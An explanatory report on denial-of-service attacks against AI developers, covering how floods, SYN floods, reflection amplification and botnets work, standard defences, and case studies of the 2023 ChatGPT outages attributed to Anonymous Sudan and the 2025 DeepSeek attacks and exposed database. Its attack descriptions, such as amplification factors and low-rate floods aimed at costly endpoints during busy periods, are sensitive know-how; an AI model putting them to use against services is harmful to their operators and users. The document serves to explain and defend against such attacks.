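# Attacks on AI companies' own infrastructure: denial-of-service campaigns and why AI developers become targets

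## How denial-of-service attacks work and what an AI company exposes to them

A denial-of-service attack is an attempt to make an online service unusable by exhausting its network, servers or computing power. An attack that comes from many machines at once is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The first reports of distributed attacks date from around 2000. AI developers came to public notice as targets in November 2023, when a group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility for outages of OpenAI's ChatGPT. AI developers also face abuse of the interfaces to their models and break-ins to their systems, which work differently from a flood of traffic and do different damage.

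### Three resources to exhaust

In *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, sorts the attacks by technique into volume-based, protocol-based and application-based. These categories correspond roughly to three things a service can run out of: network bandwidth, capacity for connections, and processing power.

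A network link carries a limited number of bits per second. If an attacker sends more than that, routers discard whatever does not fit, including genuine requests. This can happen even when the servers behind the link are nearly idle. Cloudflare (2026), a company that filters traffic for a large part of the web, estimates that 100 megabits per second (Mbps) can overwhelm a server or website and that 100 gigabits per second (Gbps) can knock most unprotected data centres offline. It calls attacks "hyper-volumetric" when they exceed 1 terabit, 1 billion packets or 1 million requests per second.

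Attackers can also exhaust a server's capacity to hold connections. Before a browser and a server exchange content over TCP, the protocol beneath much of the web, the browser sends an opening packet called a SYN. The server sets aside memory for the connection and replies, and the browser confirms. In a SYN flood, the attacker sends opening packets with forged sender addresses. The server reserves memory for each one, replies to the forged addresses, and waits for confirmations that do not come, until it has no memory left for real visitors. Attackers can also use genuine addresses and hold many connections open. *The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2024) points out that this puts little strain on the sending network, so it attracts little attention there. Firewalls can run out of resources too, as can load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers.

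An attack on the application sends complete requests of the kind the service is built to answer. The network link has spare capacity and the connections succeed, but the software behind them cannot keep up. NCSC New Zealand's *Preparing for and mitigating Denial of service (DoS) incidents* warns that a few requests to a resource-intensive function can take a system offline while badly tuned protection tools detect nothing unusual. Attackers often combine techniques, so a single incident can strain the link, the connection tables and the application at the same time.

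### Botnets, reflection and HTTP floods

Most large attacks need more machines than one person owns, so attackers use botnets. A botnet's operator looks for poorly secured devices on the internet, takes control of them remotely and sets them to follow instructions from a command server. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Preparing for and responding to denial-of-service attacks* (2011, last updated March 2025) lists smart televisions, kettles and vacuum cleaners among the devices that can be used this way. When the operator names a target, the command server relays the order and every device starts sending traffic to the target, usually without its owner's knowledge.

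The person who wants the attack doesn't need any of this skill either. Botnet operators rent out capacity through websites known as booters, where a customer picks a target and pays a fee for a set time, according to NCSC Ireland's *User Datagram Protocol (UDP) Based Denial-of-Service (DoS) Attack*. Police occasionally seize these sites, but Hiesgen and colleagues found no lasting fall in reflection attacks after two large operations in December 2022 and May 2023. Booters often return within months under new names. The rental market is also a serious obstacle to attribution, which means identifying who carried out an attack. The addresses in a victim's logs lead to compromised devices, such as someone's television, and even the botnet's operator may only have been working for a customer.

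Reflection multiplies traffic without a larger botnet. It exploits UDP, a protocol that skips the greeting and does not check the sender's address. The attacker writes the victim's address in the sender field of a small query and sends it to an ordinary public server, for instance one that looks up domain names (a DNS server). The server replies to the address it finds in the query, so the reply goes to the victim. If the reply is larger than the query, the attacker has gained traffic:

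amplification factor = size of reply ÷ size of query

A 60-byte query that draws a 3,000-byte reply has an amplification factor of 3,000 ÷ 60 = 50. An attacker who sends 1 Gbps of such queries, spread over many servers, directs 50 Gbps at the victim. These figures are realistic for DNS. AWS's *UDP reflection attacks* describes a 64-byte request that produces over 3,400 bytes, and CISA's *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks* puts the DNS factor at 28 to 54. Other protocols have much higher factors. The factor is 557 for NTP, which synchronises clocks, and between 10,000 and 51,000 for memcached, a data-caching program that some operators have left open to the internet. These factors count only the contents of the packets. Every packet also carries addressing information, which makes up a larger share of a small query than of a large reply, so the real gain is somewhat smaller.

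Network operators could stop reflection attacks at their source by discarding packets whose sender address does not belong to the network they come from. An industry campaign to encourage this seems to have had some effect. Netscout, a company that sells DDoS protection, credited it with a 17% fall in reflection attacks in 2022. Hiesgen and colleagues, who compared data from universities and companies, also saw falls of varying size between 2021 and 2022. In 2023, reflection attacks rose again at four of the five observation points they used to track them.

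An HTTP flood cannot use forged addresses, because a web server answers a request only after the handshake that opens a connection, and a machine using a forged address never receives the server's half of that handshake. The attacker therefore needs many machines with real addresses. Suppose that 10,000 hijacked machines each send 2 requests a second. The service receives 20,000 requests a second, but each machine behaves like a person clicking quickly through the site. A rule that blocks any address sending more than 10 requests a second would block none of them. At 1,000 bytes per request, the traffic comes to 160 Mbps, under 2% of a 10 Gbps connection. Whether the service stays up depends on how much work each request causes.

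### Standard defences, and the limits of caching

The simplest defence is to have more capacity than the attacker. Few organisations can afford this alone, so they use a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose machines in many cities receive the traffic first. Cloudflare advertises 500 terabits per second of capacity across more than 330 cities. This protection fails if the attacker learns the address of the customer's own server and sends traffic straight to it, so the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to keep that address hidden and accept connections only from the CDN.

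One way to filter out hostile traffic is scrubbing, in which a specialist firm inspects the traffic, drops what it recognises as an attack and forwards the rest. A cruder method is blackholing, in which network operators discard all traffic bound for the address under attack. This spares the rest of the network, but users of that address lose the service, as they would if the attack had succeeded. Both methods have to start automatically because attacks often end before an engineer could have read the alert. According to Cloudflare's report on the third quarter of 2026, 96% of network-layer attacks ended within ten minutes.

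Rate limits cap how many requests one address or account may make in a given time. They work well against a few senders that each make many requests, but badly against the 10,000 low-volume senders in the example above, unless the limit is so low that it also blocks customers. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, can add a second check, but it also puts off some legitimate users, especially those who rely on accessibility tools.

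Caching lets a CDN answer repeat requests without using the publisher's server. If thousands of people ask for the same news article, the CDN sends them a stored copy, so an HTTP flood against that article puts very little load on the publisher's server. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that organisations also prepare a static version of their website that needs hardly any processing, for use during an attack.

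Caching helps a chatbot much less. Its answer depends on the user's latest message and the conversation before it, and two users seldom send exactly the same text. Even when they do, the model may word its answer differently. A stored answer is therefore rarely the right one, and nearly every accepted request reaches the expensive hardware that runs the model. Developers can cache the login page, help pages and images, and they can reuse part of the computation when many requests begin with the same text, but they still have to generate the answer. NCSC New Zealand's emergency advice to switch off dynamic content does not help much either, because dynamic content is the product of an AI service. CAPTCHAs don't work on the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model, because its legitimate callers are programs. However, API callers must identify themselves with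 a key, so the developer can set limits per customer instead of per IP address.

### What an AI company exposes

Anyone can reach some parts of an AI developer's infrastructure, while others should be accessible only from inside the company. The table describes a typical company that keeps its models private and sells access to them.

| Part | What it does | Does it face the internet? |
|---|---|---|
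| Website and login | Serves pages and checks accounts | Yes |
| API | Takes requests from customers' software | Yes, though callers need a key |
| Inference clusters | Run trained models to answer requests | Indirectly, through the website and the API |
| Training clusters | Produce new models | No public entrance; staff and suppliers have access |
| Weight storage | Holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training | No public entrance |
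| Suppliers | Provide cloud computing, chips, domain names and traffic filtering | Many do |
| Model hosts | Store or run models made by others, as Hugging Face does | Yes, for uploads and downloads |

A flood can hit the website, the login system and the API directly. The inference clusters sit behind them, but an attacker can still put load on the clusters by sending requests that the front end accepts. If the login system fails, users cannot reach a model that is still running. A flood against the DNS servers that translate a company's domain names into addresses can make all its services unreachable, even if no attack traffic reaches the company's own machines.

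Customers don't need to connect to training clusters or weight storage. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes separate research environments built on Microsoft's Azure cloud and ranks unreleased weights as the most important asset inside them. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model. OpenAI says that models have to be accessible online to be useful and that this leaves them open to attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. A company can store the master copy of its weights offline, but not the copies that serve customers.

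These parts are also less separate than the table suggests. One OpenAI team manages the clusters for both inference and training and has been bringing in outside suppliers of processors on a large scale, according to the software vendor ZenML's summary of a 2026 talk by two of the team's engineers. Research clusters also run finished models. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had paused some of that work, in runs where models could execute code, after a security incident involving Hugging Face. In a statement on its partnerships with governments, OpenAI lists insiders, physical security and the supply chain among the risks it must cover, none of which a traffic filter addresses.

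### Availability, confidentiality and integrity

Security engineers try to protect a system's availability, confidentiality and integrity. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can access secrets, which for an AI company include model weights, training methods and customers' conversations. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with data or software, for instance by altering a model or its training data.

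A denial-of-service attack disrupts access to a service but does not by itself copy or change data. Taking a chatbot offline for a day, for example, does not expose its model weights. It is easy to confuse an outage with a breach, and people sometimes encourage that confusion deliberately. Before the 2024 US election, the FBI and CISA warned the public that denial-of-service attacks might block access to election information without affecting the integrity of the vote, and that attackers might falsely present the attacks as evidence of a compromise.

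A denial-of-service attack can hide other malicious activity because the flood fills logs and occupies staff. NCSC New Zealand advises defenders to look for such activity during an attack. *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), by CISA, the FBI and others, describes a precedent outside the AI industry, in which groups flooded a network to make a simultaneous break-in to industrial control systems easier. Investigators still need separate evidence to establish that a break-in occurred.

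### Four grades of evidence

An attacker's own claim is the weakest evidence of an attack. Hacktivists, attackers who claim a political or religious cause, want attention, and CISA and its partners found that the pro-Russia groups they studied "regularly make false or exaggerated claims" about attacks on critical infrastructure. Real attacks often achieve little as well. ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* attributes almost 80% of recorded incidents to hacktivism, mostly low-impact DDoS campaigns, and only 2% of the hacktivist incidents disrupted a service. A claim that coincides with an outage is stronger evidence, but only if the group made it before the outage became public, since anyone can read a status page and take credit afterward.

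A victim's confirmation is stronger evidence because the victim has the logs, but the victim is also an interested party. A company that ran short of servers on a busy day may prefer to blame an attack, and one that was attacked may prefer to say nothing. Even honest engineers can be unsure, since DDoS, software faults and sudden popularity can all cause slow pages, crashes and overloaded processors. Victims can usually establish that hostile traffic arrived, but seldom who paid for it.

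The quality of third-party measurements of attacks depends on what the observer can see. Hiesgen and colleagues compared ten data sets covering 2019 to 2023 and found more differences than similarities. Network telescopes, which monitor large blocks of unused addresses, detect SYN floods with random forged senders because some of the victim's replies go to those addresses. Honeypots, decoy servers that pose as reflectors, record reflection attacks when an attacker happens to choose them. Neither instrument is built to detect an HTTP flood from real addresses, so outsiders depend heavily on the firms that protect the victim for data on this type of attack. After reading 24 industry reports, the same researchers concluded that the main purpose of such reports is to promote protection services, that even the most detailed do not explain their methods clearly, and that some select numbers that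 make the threat look larger. A vendor's count of attacks on its own network is useful evidence about that network, but much weaker evidence about the internet as a whole.

Court filings are the best public evidence of who carried out an attack, but they are the last to appear, often years after the event. Investigators can seize servers, read private messages and trace payments, which victims and measurement firms cannot do. An indictment is an allegation until a court has tested it or the defendant has pleaded guilty. It also may not establish what caused a particular outage, because a person can be guilty of sending attack traffic to a service that was already failing for another reason.

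## November 2023: the ChatGPT outages claimed by Anonymous Sudan

OpenAI's services suffered three disruptions between 7 and 9 November 2023, and the company linked only the last of them to an attack in its status notices. Press reports soon treated all three as a single event with the same cause, and Anonymous Sudan took credit for it. Almost a year later, US prosecutors charged two Sudanese brothers with running the group, which many analysts had believed was a Russian front at the time of the outages.

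### Three disruptions in three days

OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023) covers the later part of this sequence. The times for the major outage come from IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2023), a copy of OpenAI's notice on a site that monitors other companies' status pages. All times are Pacific.

| Date and time | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| 7 November | Partial outages |
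| 8 November, 5:42 to 7:16 | Errors in all services, then a fix; no cause given |
| 8 November, 12:03 | A new problem under investigation |
| 8 November, 12:41 | A fix in place |
| 8 November, 17:23 | Periodic outages of ChatGPT and the API continue |
| 8 November, 19:49 | Traffic resembling a DDoS attack is causing the periodic outages |
| 9 November, 13:21 | Service back to normal |

The major outage lasted 94 minutes and also stopped products that other companies had built on OpenAI's models. One of these companies was Forethought AI, which sells customer-support software. Its notice, *OpenAI service down that partially impacts certain services* (2023), lists the same start and end times. During the outage, Forethought's software could not write replies, and one of its email products stopped answering customers.

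Kelly, in *OpenAI says ChatGPT outages may be caused by targeted attack*, reported for CNN that people who tried to use OpenAI's tools that day saw a message that the platform was at capacity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed this to far heavier use than expected of the new features the company had announced at a developer event earlier that week. According to The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023), OpenAI was releasing the features in stages and expected more instability in the short term.

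The explanation was plausible, but OpenAI's engineers already knew that a rush of customers can look like an attack. When ChatGPT first launched, they mistook its real users for a DDoS attack, according to The Stack.

OpenAI changed its account on the evening of 8 November, writing that it was dealing with periodic outages "due to an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack". By then the notice on the periodic outages had been open for almost eight hours, and the morning's major outage had been over for more than twelve. OpenAI did not say how much traffic there was, which part of the service it reached or who had sent it, and did not mention the morning outage.

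SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* reported that OpenAI had confirmed an apparent DDoS attack as the cause of the major outage. OpenAI's two notices do not establish this, though it may well be right, since the same attacker could have been active all day. Altman's explanation could also be partly right, because less hostile traffic can bring down a service when new features have already used up most of its capacity.

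OpenAI also told CNN that the incident had not compromised any user information. The group did not claim to have stolen data in any of the posts about OpenAI that prosecutors later quoted.

### What Anonymous Sudan claimed

Anonymous Sudan appeared in January 2023 and presented itself as a hacktivist group that defended Sudan and Islam. It announced its attacks through Telegram channels that had as many as 80,000 subscribers. By November it had disrupted Microsoft's Outlook email service and the payment company Stripe.

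Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility before OpenAI issued its evening statement. Search Engine Journal (2023) reproduced a social media post, written during a major outage, reporting that the group was taking credit. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) describes three of the group's own posts from 8 November. In the first two, the group said that some ChatGPT functions had stopped working and that the ChatGPT link was "completely dead now worldwide". In the third, it promised to force OpenAI to admit that it was under a DDoS attack. That threat would have made little sense after 19:49, when OpenAI had more or less admitted it, so the group seems to have named the right type of attack while OpenAI's chief executive was still talking about demand.

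The timing is only weak evidence for the claim. Anyone could see that ChatGPT was down, and a group that specialises in DDoS attacks would naturally say that it had used one. Anonymous Sudan often backed up its posts with links to Check Host, a public service that tests whether a website responds but cannot show why it is unreachable.

The group also often argued with its victims about the cause of outages. In June 2023 it accused Microsoft of lying about a "technical issue", continued the attack and demanded $1 million to stop, according to the indictment. When it threatened OpenAI, it told the company to learn from Microsoft's experience.

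Bloomberg said at the time, in a report republished by Insurance Journal, that it could not independently verify Anonymous Sudan's claim. OpenAI did not identify the source of the traffic.

### The stated reasons and the December threats

Paganini (2023), in *DDoS attack leads to significant disruption in ChatGPT services*, reproduced the group's reasons for choosing OpenAI. There were four:

- OpenAI was cooperating with Israel. The group pointed to Altman's meetings with Israeli officials, including Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and to his stated willingness to invest in the country.
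- Armies and intelligence agencies, including Israel's Mossad, were using AI to develop weapons and to oppress Palestinians.
- OpenAI was an American company, and the group was still attacking any American company.
- ChatGPT was biased in favour of Israel and against Palestinians, and somebody had to fix this.

The third reason would have applied to almost any of the group's targets that autumn. Prosecutors allege that in the eleven days before the attack on OpenAI, the group attacked CNN, the Washington Post, the Associated Press, Yahoo News, PayPal and the retailer Target. On 9 November it attacked Cloudflare. The group made no complaint about AI when it attacked most of these other companies.

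The complaint about bias is different because it concerns what the model writes. The group raised it again in December 2023, threatening to keep attacking until OpenAI changed ChatGPT's behaviour. SC Media reported that the group accused the chatbot of spreading anti-Palestinian views. The group also demanded that OpenAI dismiss its head of research platform, Tal Broda, over posts on X in which he had allegedly opposed calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and denied Palestine's existence. A DDoS attack cannot alter a model, so the group was trying to use downtime to pressure OpenAI into changing it.

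There is much less evidence for the December attacks than for the November ones. SC Media described renewed disruption to ChatGPT, but OpenAI had not confirmed the group's claims. Prosecutors list no attack on OpenAI in December, although they list attacks that month on Europol, Dubai's airport and the Red Cross. The list is not meant to be complete, so the omission doesn't rule out an attack. The next AI target listed is Elon Musk's company xAI. Prosecutors allege that the group attacked api.x.ai, an address for its Grok model, on 6 January 2024.

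### The Distributed Cloud Attack Tool

Anonymous Sudan, which Cloudflare calls LameDuck, sold access to its attack tool as the "Godzilla Botnet", "SkyNet" and later "InfraShutdown". The first two names are misleading because, according to Cloudflare's *Inside LameDuck* (2024), the tool was not a botnet of hijacked household devices. The FBI calls it the Distributed Cloud Attack Tool.

The tool had three layers. An operator entered a target on a control server, which passed the order to a set of rented cloud servers. Those servers generated the requests and sent them through open proxies, which are machines that relay traffic for anyone. The proxies' owners had nothing to do with the group. The requests reached the victim from thousands of different addresses, all belonging to the proxies.

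A rented server in a data centre can send far more traffic than a hacked television, and the attacker doesn't have to break into it first. But renting costs money, and Cloudflare says the apparent expense made some researchers doubt that the group consisted of grassroots activists. Investigators later found that the group was defrauding hosting companies, according to a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes also ran. The group moved quickly from account to account, often before the first bill was due. Akamai, which runs the hosting service Linode, describes the same fraud in *Takedown von Anonymous Sudan* and says it found and destroyed thousands of the group's virtual machines.

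Cloudflare saw the group use HTTP floods and sometimes combine them with other kinds of traffic. Three of its observations help to explain how a small group could disrupt large companies:

- The group kept the number of requests per second fairly low, so that they blended in with real visitors.
- In some attacks it chose costly pages or functions, ones that make the victim's servers do a lot of work for each request.
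- Against some targets it waited for busy periods, when the service had little capacity to spare.

CrowdStrike, another security company that helped with the investigation, also says the group was good at finding vulnerable API endpoints, the addresses to which software sends its requests. Overloading one of these could make a whole service unusable.

Cloudflare was describing the group's methods across many victims. It did not publish measurements of the traffic that reached OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attackers targeted the model, the login page or something else. The methods would suit an attack on a chatbot, which has to compute nearly every answer afresh, during the busy week of a popular launch.

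The group's own statements about its power varied. In September 2023 it boasted on Telegram that it was preparing to handle over 100 million requests per second. In an advertisement on 12 November, a few days after the attack on OpenAI, it offered to sell a way around Cloudflare's protection and promised that 10,000 requests per second would then be enough to take down a site. Both figures were sales talk, but the smaller one is closer to what Cloudflare observed. Prosecutors quote a private message from April 2023 in which one of the accused asked for help attacking Google with a lower-level flood because he could not manage it himself.

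### Why so many analysts suspected Russia

When ChatGPT went down, most observers thought the name Anonymous Sudan was a disguise. SecurityWeek wrote that the group did not appear to have ties to Sudan. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the incident as "apparently tied to the Kremlin".

The suspicion was reasonable. The group posted in Russian as well as Arabic and English, and for a time it claimed to be working with Killnet, a pro-Russian hacktivist group. It attacked Ukrainian state organisations and transport in the Baltic countries, which are unlikely targets for a Sudanese nationalist group. Netscout found that the group often ignored actions against Sudan or Islam by non-Western countries and that its operations mostly suited the Kremlin's goals. When Bloomberg asked in June 2023, a spokesperson for the group denied working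 for Russia and explained that every country hostile to Islam was also hostile to Russia.

These points all concern the group's behaviour, though, and none identifies a person. A group can adopt a language, choose targets and declare alliances because it wants allies or publicity. According to the indictment, one of the accused attacked several Dutch airports in January 2023 and announced it in English and Russian. He then asked another Telegram user whether he ran a channel called Anonymous Russia, and asked him to share the announcement. Either an agent of the Russian state or a newcomer looking for an audience might have done that.

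### How investigators found the brothers

Evidence from Anonymous Sudan's servers changed most people's minds. Big Pipes, a group of volunteers from several companies who work together against DDoS attacks, found a hacker's nickname in a program on one important server. The nickname led them to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and from there to email accounts that the FBI obtained a warrant to search. Prosecutors say that a program connecting Anonymous Sudan's servers contained the comment "Coded with love by", followed by the name "Alaa Sala" and a Telegram handle.

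In March 2024 authorities abroad arrested the brothers, and the FBI seized the servers that ran the tool. CrowdStrike points out that the group went quiet at the same time, which is further evidence that investigators had found the right people.

A US court unsealed the indictment on 16 October 2024. It names two brothers, Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, 22, and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, 27. Prosecutors allege that Ahmed ran the infrastructure, directed attacks and posted the claims, while Alaa wrote and maintained code. They mention three other members but do not charge them. Both brothers are charged with conspiracy to damage protected computers, and Ahmed also faces three charges of damaging them. The Record's *Sudanese brothers charged for ‘Anonymous Sudan’ attacks targeting critical infrastructure, government agencies* (2024) gives the maximum sentences as life in prison for Ahmed and five years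 for Alaa. The possible life sentence comes from an attack on the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, which had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

Justice Department officials said that people had used the tool for more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. That figure includes attacks by customers as well as those the brothers carried out for their cause. The brothers rented the tool out for as little as $100 a day, and Cloudflare says the tool had more than 100 users. Cloudflare admits that it is hard to tell the group's own attacks from those of its customers.

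### What the indictment adds about OpenAI

Prosecutors allege that Ahmed Omer or another member attacked OpenAI's servers from 7 to 8 November 2023 and caused significant disruption to ChatGPT. These dates cover more than OpenAI's own statement did, including the partial outages and the morning of the major outage. However, they do not establish what caused those disruptions, because the indictment gives no hours and does not link the attack to a specific outage.

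There is also less published evidence for this allegation than for some others. For the attacks on CNN, the Washington Post, the Associated Press, Yahoo News and Target, prosecutors describe private messages in which Ahmed Omer sent screenshots of the group's server logs. For OpenAI, they describe only public posts and allege that the attack ran through the group's server. The FBI may have logs from that server that prosecutors have not yet needed to describe.

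A trial might not resolve this either, because a jury could convict both brothers without deciding anything about ChatGPT. OpenAI appears only in the conspiracy charge, where four of the 145 numbered items cover the alleged attack and the group's three posts about it. The three damage charges concern Microsoft, the video game company Riot Games and Cedars-Sinai.

The case for Anonymous Sudan's responsibility is fairly strong. The group claimed a DDoS attack before OpenAI acknowledged one, OpenAI then reported traffic of that kind, and prosecutors with access to the group's servers allege that it attacked OpenAI on those dates. The evidence is weakest for the link between the attack and the 94-minute outage that most people remember.

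### The remaining dispute over Russia

Several investigators told the Washington Post that they had found no evidence that officials in Russia, Sudan or any other country were involved. Martin Estrada, then the US attorney in Los Angeles, said there was no sign of outside funding. CrowdStrike calls the indictment strong evidence against the theory that the group was a front for a government.

Cloudflare, which also assisted the investigation, accepts that two Sudanese brothers led the group but argues that the charges against them don't rule out Russian involvement. It cites the group's use of Russian, its cooperation with Killnet and its attacks on targets that mattered to Moscow. Cloudflare also suggests that the group may have had Sudanese reasons for some of this, since both Russian and Ukrainian forces have been active in Sudan. Russia's shift of support towards Sudan's army, which Cloudflare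 offers as another possible reason, cannot explain attacks in 2023 because it happened in the summer of 2024, months after the brothers' arrest.

Nobody in this disagreement still maintains that Russians were posing as Sudanese. They disagree about whether someone in Russia encouraged, advised or rewarded the brothers, and Cloudflare offers no direct evidence of that. The prosecutors' office that charged the Omers did not allege state backing, though it has done so in other cases. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Combat Two Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Criminal Hacking Groups*, for example, announces the office's charges against a Ukrainian woman for attacks in support of Russia's geopolitical interests. The brothers most likely ran their own operation and cooperated with pro-Russian groups when it suited them.

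When prosecutors announced the charges, the brothers had been in custody abroad for about seven months. Krebs on Security (2024) noted that the government would not say where. Estrada declined to say whether the United States would seek their extradition. As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of an extradition, guilty plea or trial, so the charges remain allegations.

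## January 2025: the attacks on DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, released its R1 reasoning model on 20 January 2025. Within about a week, its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and the company had announced that its services were under attack. It did not name the kind of attack or the attacker, and did not answer questions from TechTarget, a technology news site. No group seems to have claimed responsibility. The evidence comes mostly from Chinese security companies that monitored the attacks from outside.

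### The sequence of attacks

NSFOCUS, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, gives the most exact times in *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025). XLab, the research unit of the security company Qi An Xin, gave its own findings to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which published them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) and, a day later, in *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). All times in the table are Beijing time, 13 hours ahead of New York.

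| Date and time | Event | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 7 and 13 January | Suspected HTTP floods through proxies | XLab |
| 20 January, 23:21 | Reflection attack on the chat service | NSFOCUS |
| 20 and 22 to 26 January | Mostly reflection attacks, with a few HTTP floods | XLab |
| 25 January, 11:18 | Second reflection attack on the chat service | NSFOCUS |
| 25 January, 15:33 | First reflection attack on the API | NSFOCUS |
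| 26 January, 13:12 | Second reflection attack on the API | NSFOCUS |
| 27 January, 18:09 | Third reflection attack on the API | NSFOCUS |
| 27 and 28 January | Surge of HTTP floods through proxies | XLab |
| 28 January, 00:06 | Notice of "large-scale malicious attacks" | DeepSeek |
| 28 January, 03:00 to 04:00 | Peak of the HTTP floods; mass password guessing begins | XLab |
| 28 January, 13:12 and 15:01 | Reflection attacks on the website, API and chat service after a change of address | NSFOCUS |
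| 30 January, about 01:00 and 02:00 | Two waves from the botnets HailBot and RapperBot | XLab |

The two attacks on the chat service lasted over an hour on average. They relied mainly on NTP and SSDP, a protocol that household devices use to find one another. The three attacks on the API averaged 35 minutes and used NTP and memcached. On 28 January, after DeepSeek had moved its services to a new address, the attacks averaged more than 30 minutes and used NTP and CLDAP, a protocol for directory lookups.

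XLab and NSFOCUS both saw reflection attacks on 20 January and again from 25 January, and both identified NTP and SSDP reflection. XLab says the main method changed to HTTP floods on 27 January, but NSFOCUS lists no HTTP floods, perhaps because its monitoring system could not detect them. Neither company published the size of the attacks in bits or requests per second.

The early January dates are the least certain. On 29 January XLab described a first phase of suspected HTTP floods that began on the 3rd. A day later one of its experts told Global Times that the attacks had started with reflection and that large numbers of HTTP requests were added only on the 28th. ANY.RUN, a malware-analysis company that summarised these reports, dates the first HTTP floods to 22 January. XLab inferred the first phase from a large number of requests that reached DeepSeek through proxies, but somebody collecting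 the chatbot's answers in bulk might produce the same pattern. If those requests were attacks, they began more than two weeks before R1 came out, so the model's fame cannot have provoked them.

DeepSeek published its notice shortly after midnight on 28 January in Beijing, which was late morning on 27 January in New York, so Western and Chinese reports give different dates. To keep the service running, the company temporarily limited new registrations to people with Chinese (+86) mobile numbers. Existing users could still log in. On the morning of 29 January, a Global Times reporter found a message saying the API platform was closed for maintenance and an upgrade. The chatbot's web search was still offline on 5 February, according to FastNetMon's *DeepSeek DDoS Attacks Explained* (2025).

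### Attack traffic and record demand

Somebody almost certainly attacked DeepSeek. A crowd of new users cannot cause a reflection attack, which requires somebody to forge the victim's address. It is much less clear how much of the disruption the attacks caused.

The reflection attacks alone do not explain the disruption. NSFOCUS timed three attacks on the API before DeepSeek's notice, and they lasted about 105 minutes in total over three days. Yet the API platform was unavailable on the evening of 28 January and again the next morning. NSFOCUS may have missed some attacks, but XLab described this kind of reflection traffic as fairly simple to filter out.

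HTTP floods could have done more damage, but they peaked about three hours after DeepSeek announced the attacks and restricted registration, so the company was already in difficulty. XLab noted that the peak fell between 14:00 and 15:00 on the US East Coast, and said this might indicate an attempt to cut off overseas users in particular. Many Americans were also trying out the app during those hours, when it was at the top of the download chart. XLab counted requests that came through proxies, so its figures would have left out most of these users, but they were competing with the attackers for the same servers.

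Antiy, another Chinese security company, attributed much of the disruption to demand. Its *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek* says that growth in users, API calls and simultaneous requests had kept DeepSeek's systems constantly close to overload. The attacks added to that load, and the service slowed down, rejected requests and at times failed completely. Antiy had reason to emphasise the attacks, since it sells security products and wrote admiringly of DeepSeek. That makes its acknowledgement of the demand problem more credible, though it published no measurements of DeepSeek's load.

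The limit on registration fits either explanation. It would have done nothing against a reflection attack, which does not require an account. It could have hindered attackers opening accounts in bulk, and it would certainly have slowed sign-ups by new users abroad.

DeepSeek probably had almost no spare capacity when it came under attacks that a better-prepared company could have absorbed. OpenAI may have been in a similar position in November 2023, when its chief executive blamed heavy demand hours before the company reported DDoS-like traffic. Estimating how much of DeepSeek's disruption came from the attacks and how much from limited capacity would require the company's logs, which it does not appear to have published.

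### The exposed database

In the same week, the cloud-security company Wiz took only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz's researchers had listed about 30 public DeepSeek addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and the status page. Two other addresses led to the database.

The database contained more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included users' conversations in plain text, secret API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. A visitor had full control over the database and could have changed or deleted records. Wiz thought an intruder might also have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had configured it. The researchers did not test this because they only listed what was there. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz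 reported it, and Wiz announced the discovery on 29 January, according to Fortune (2025).

DeepSeek had left the database open by mistake, and a flood of traffic does not remove a password from a database. ANY.RUN also considered the exposure probably unrelated to the attacks. Attention to DeepSeek was a cause of both events, however. Wiz decided to examine the company's security because it had suddenly become famous.

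For DeepSeek's users, the open database was arguably a more serious problem than an outage, because a stranger who copied their private conversations could keep them indefinitely. Wiz did not report that anyone else had copied any. But it also did not say how long the database had been open or who had connected to it before, so outsiders cannot rule out copying.

### HailBot and RapperBot

Two botnets joined the attacks on 30 January, two days after DeepSeek began restricting registrations. XLab saw 16 command servers, using 118 ports in total, send them commands to attack DeepSeek in two waves. There were more than 100 times as many attack commands as in the wave of 28 January. That figure counts commands rather than traffic, so it does not mean that the attack was 100 times larger.

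RapperBot and HailBot both descend from Mirai, malware that first appeared in 2016 and takes over internet-connected cameras, home routers and video recorders. Many of these devices still have their factory password, which Mirai uses to log in. It then installs itself and searches for more devices to infect. According to Antiy, the three Americans who wrote Mirai ran a company that supposedly protected customers against DDoS attacks, while they used the botnet for attacks and extortion. Mirai's source code appeared on GitHub on 30 September 2016. Since then, anyone with modest skills has been able to alter it and build a new botnet, as the makers of RapperBot and HailBot did.

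RapperBot, named for a link to a rap video in an early version, spreads mainly by guessing passwords. Newer versions can carry out nine types of attack, including SYN floods and HTTP floods. HailBot, named for the phrase "hail china mainland" that it displays when it starts, gets into devices through security flaws, including a router flaw that attackers have exploited for years. Antiy found eight types of attack in HailBot's newer version, none of them an HTTP flood, so HailBot probably strained DeepSeek's network connections more than the software behind them.

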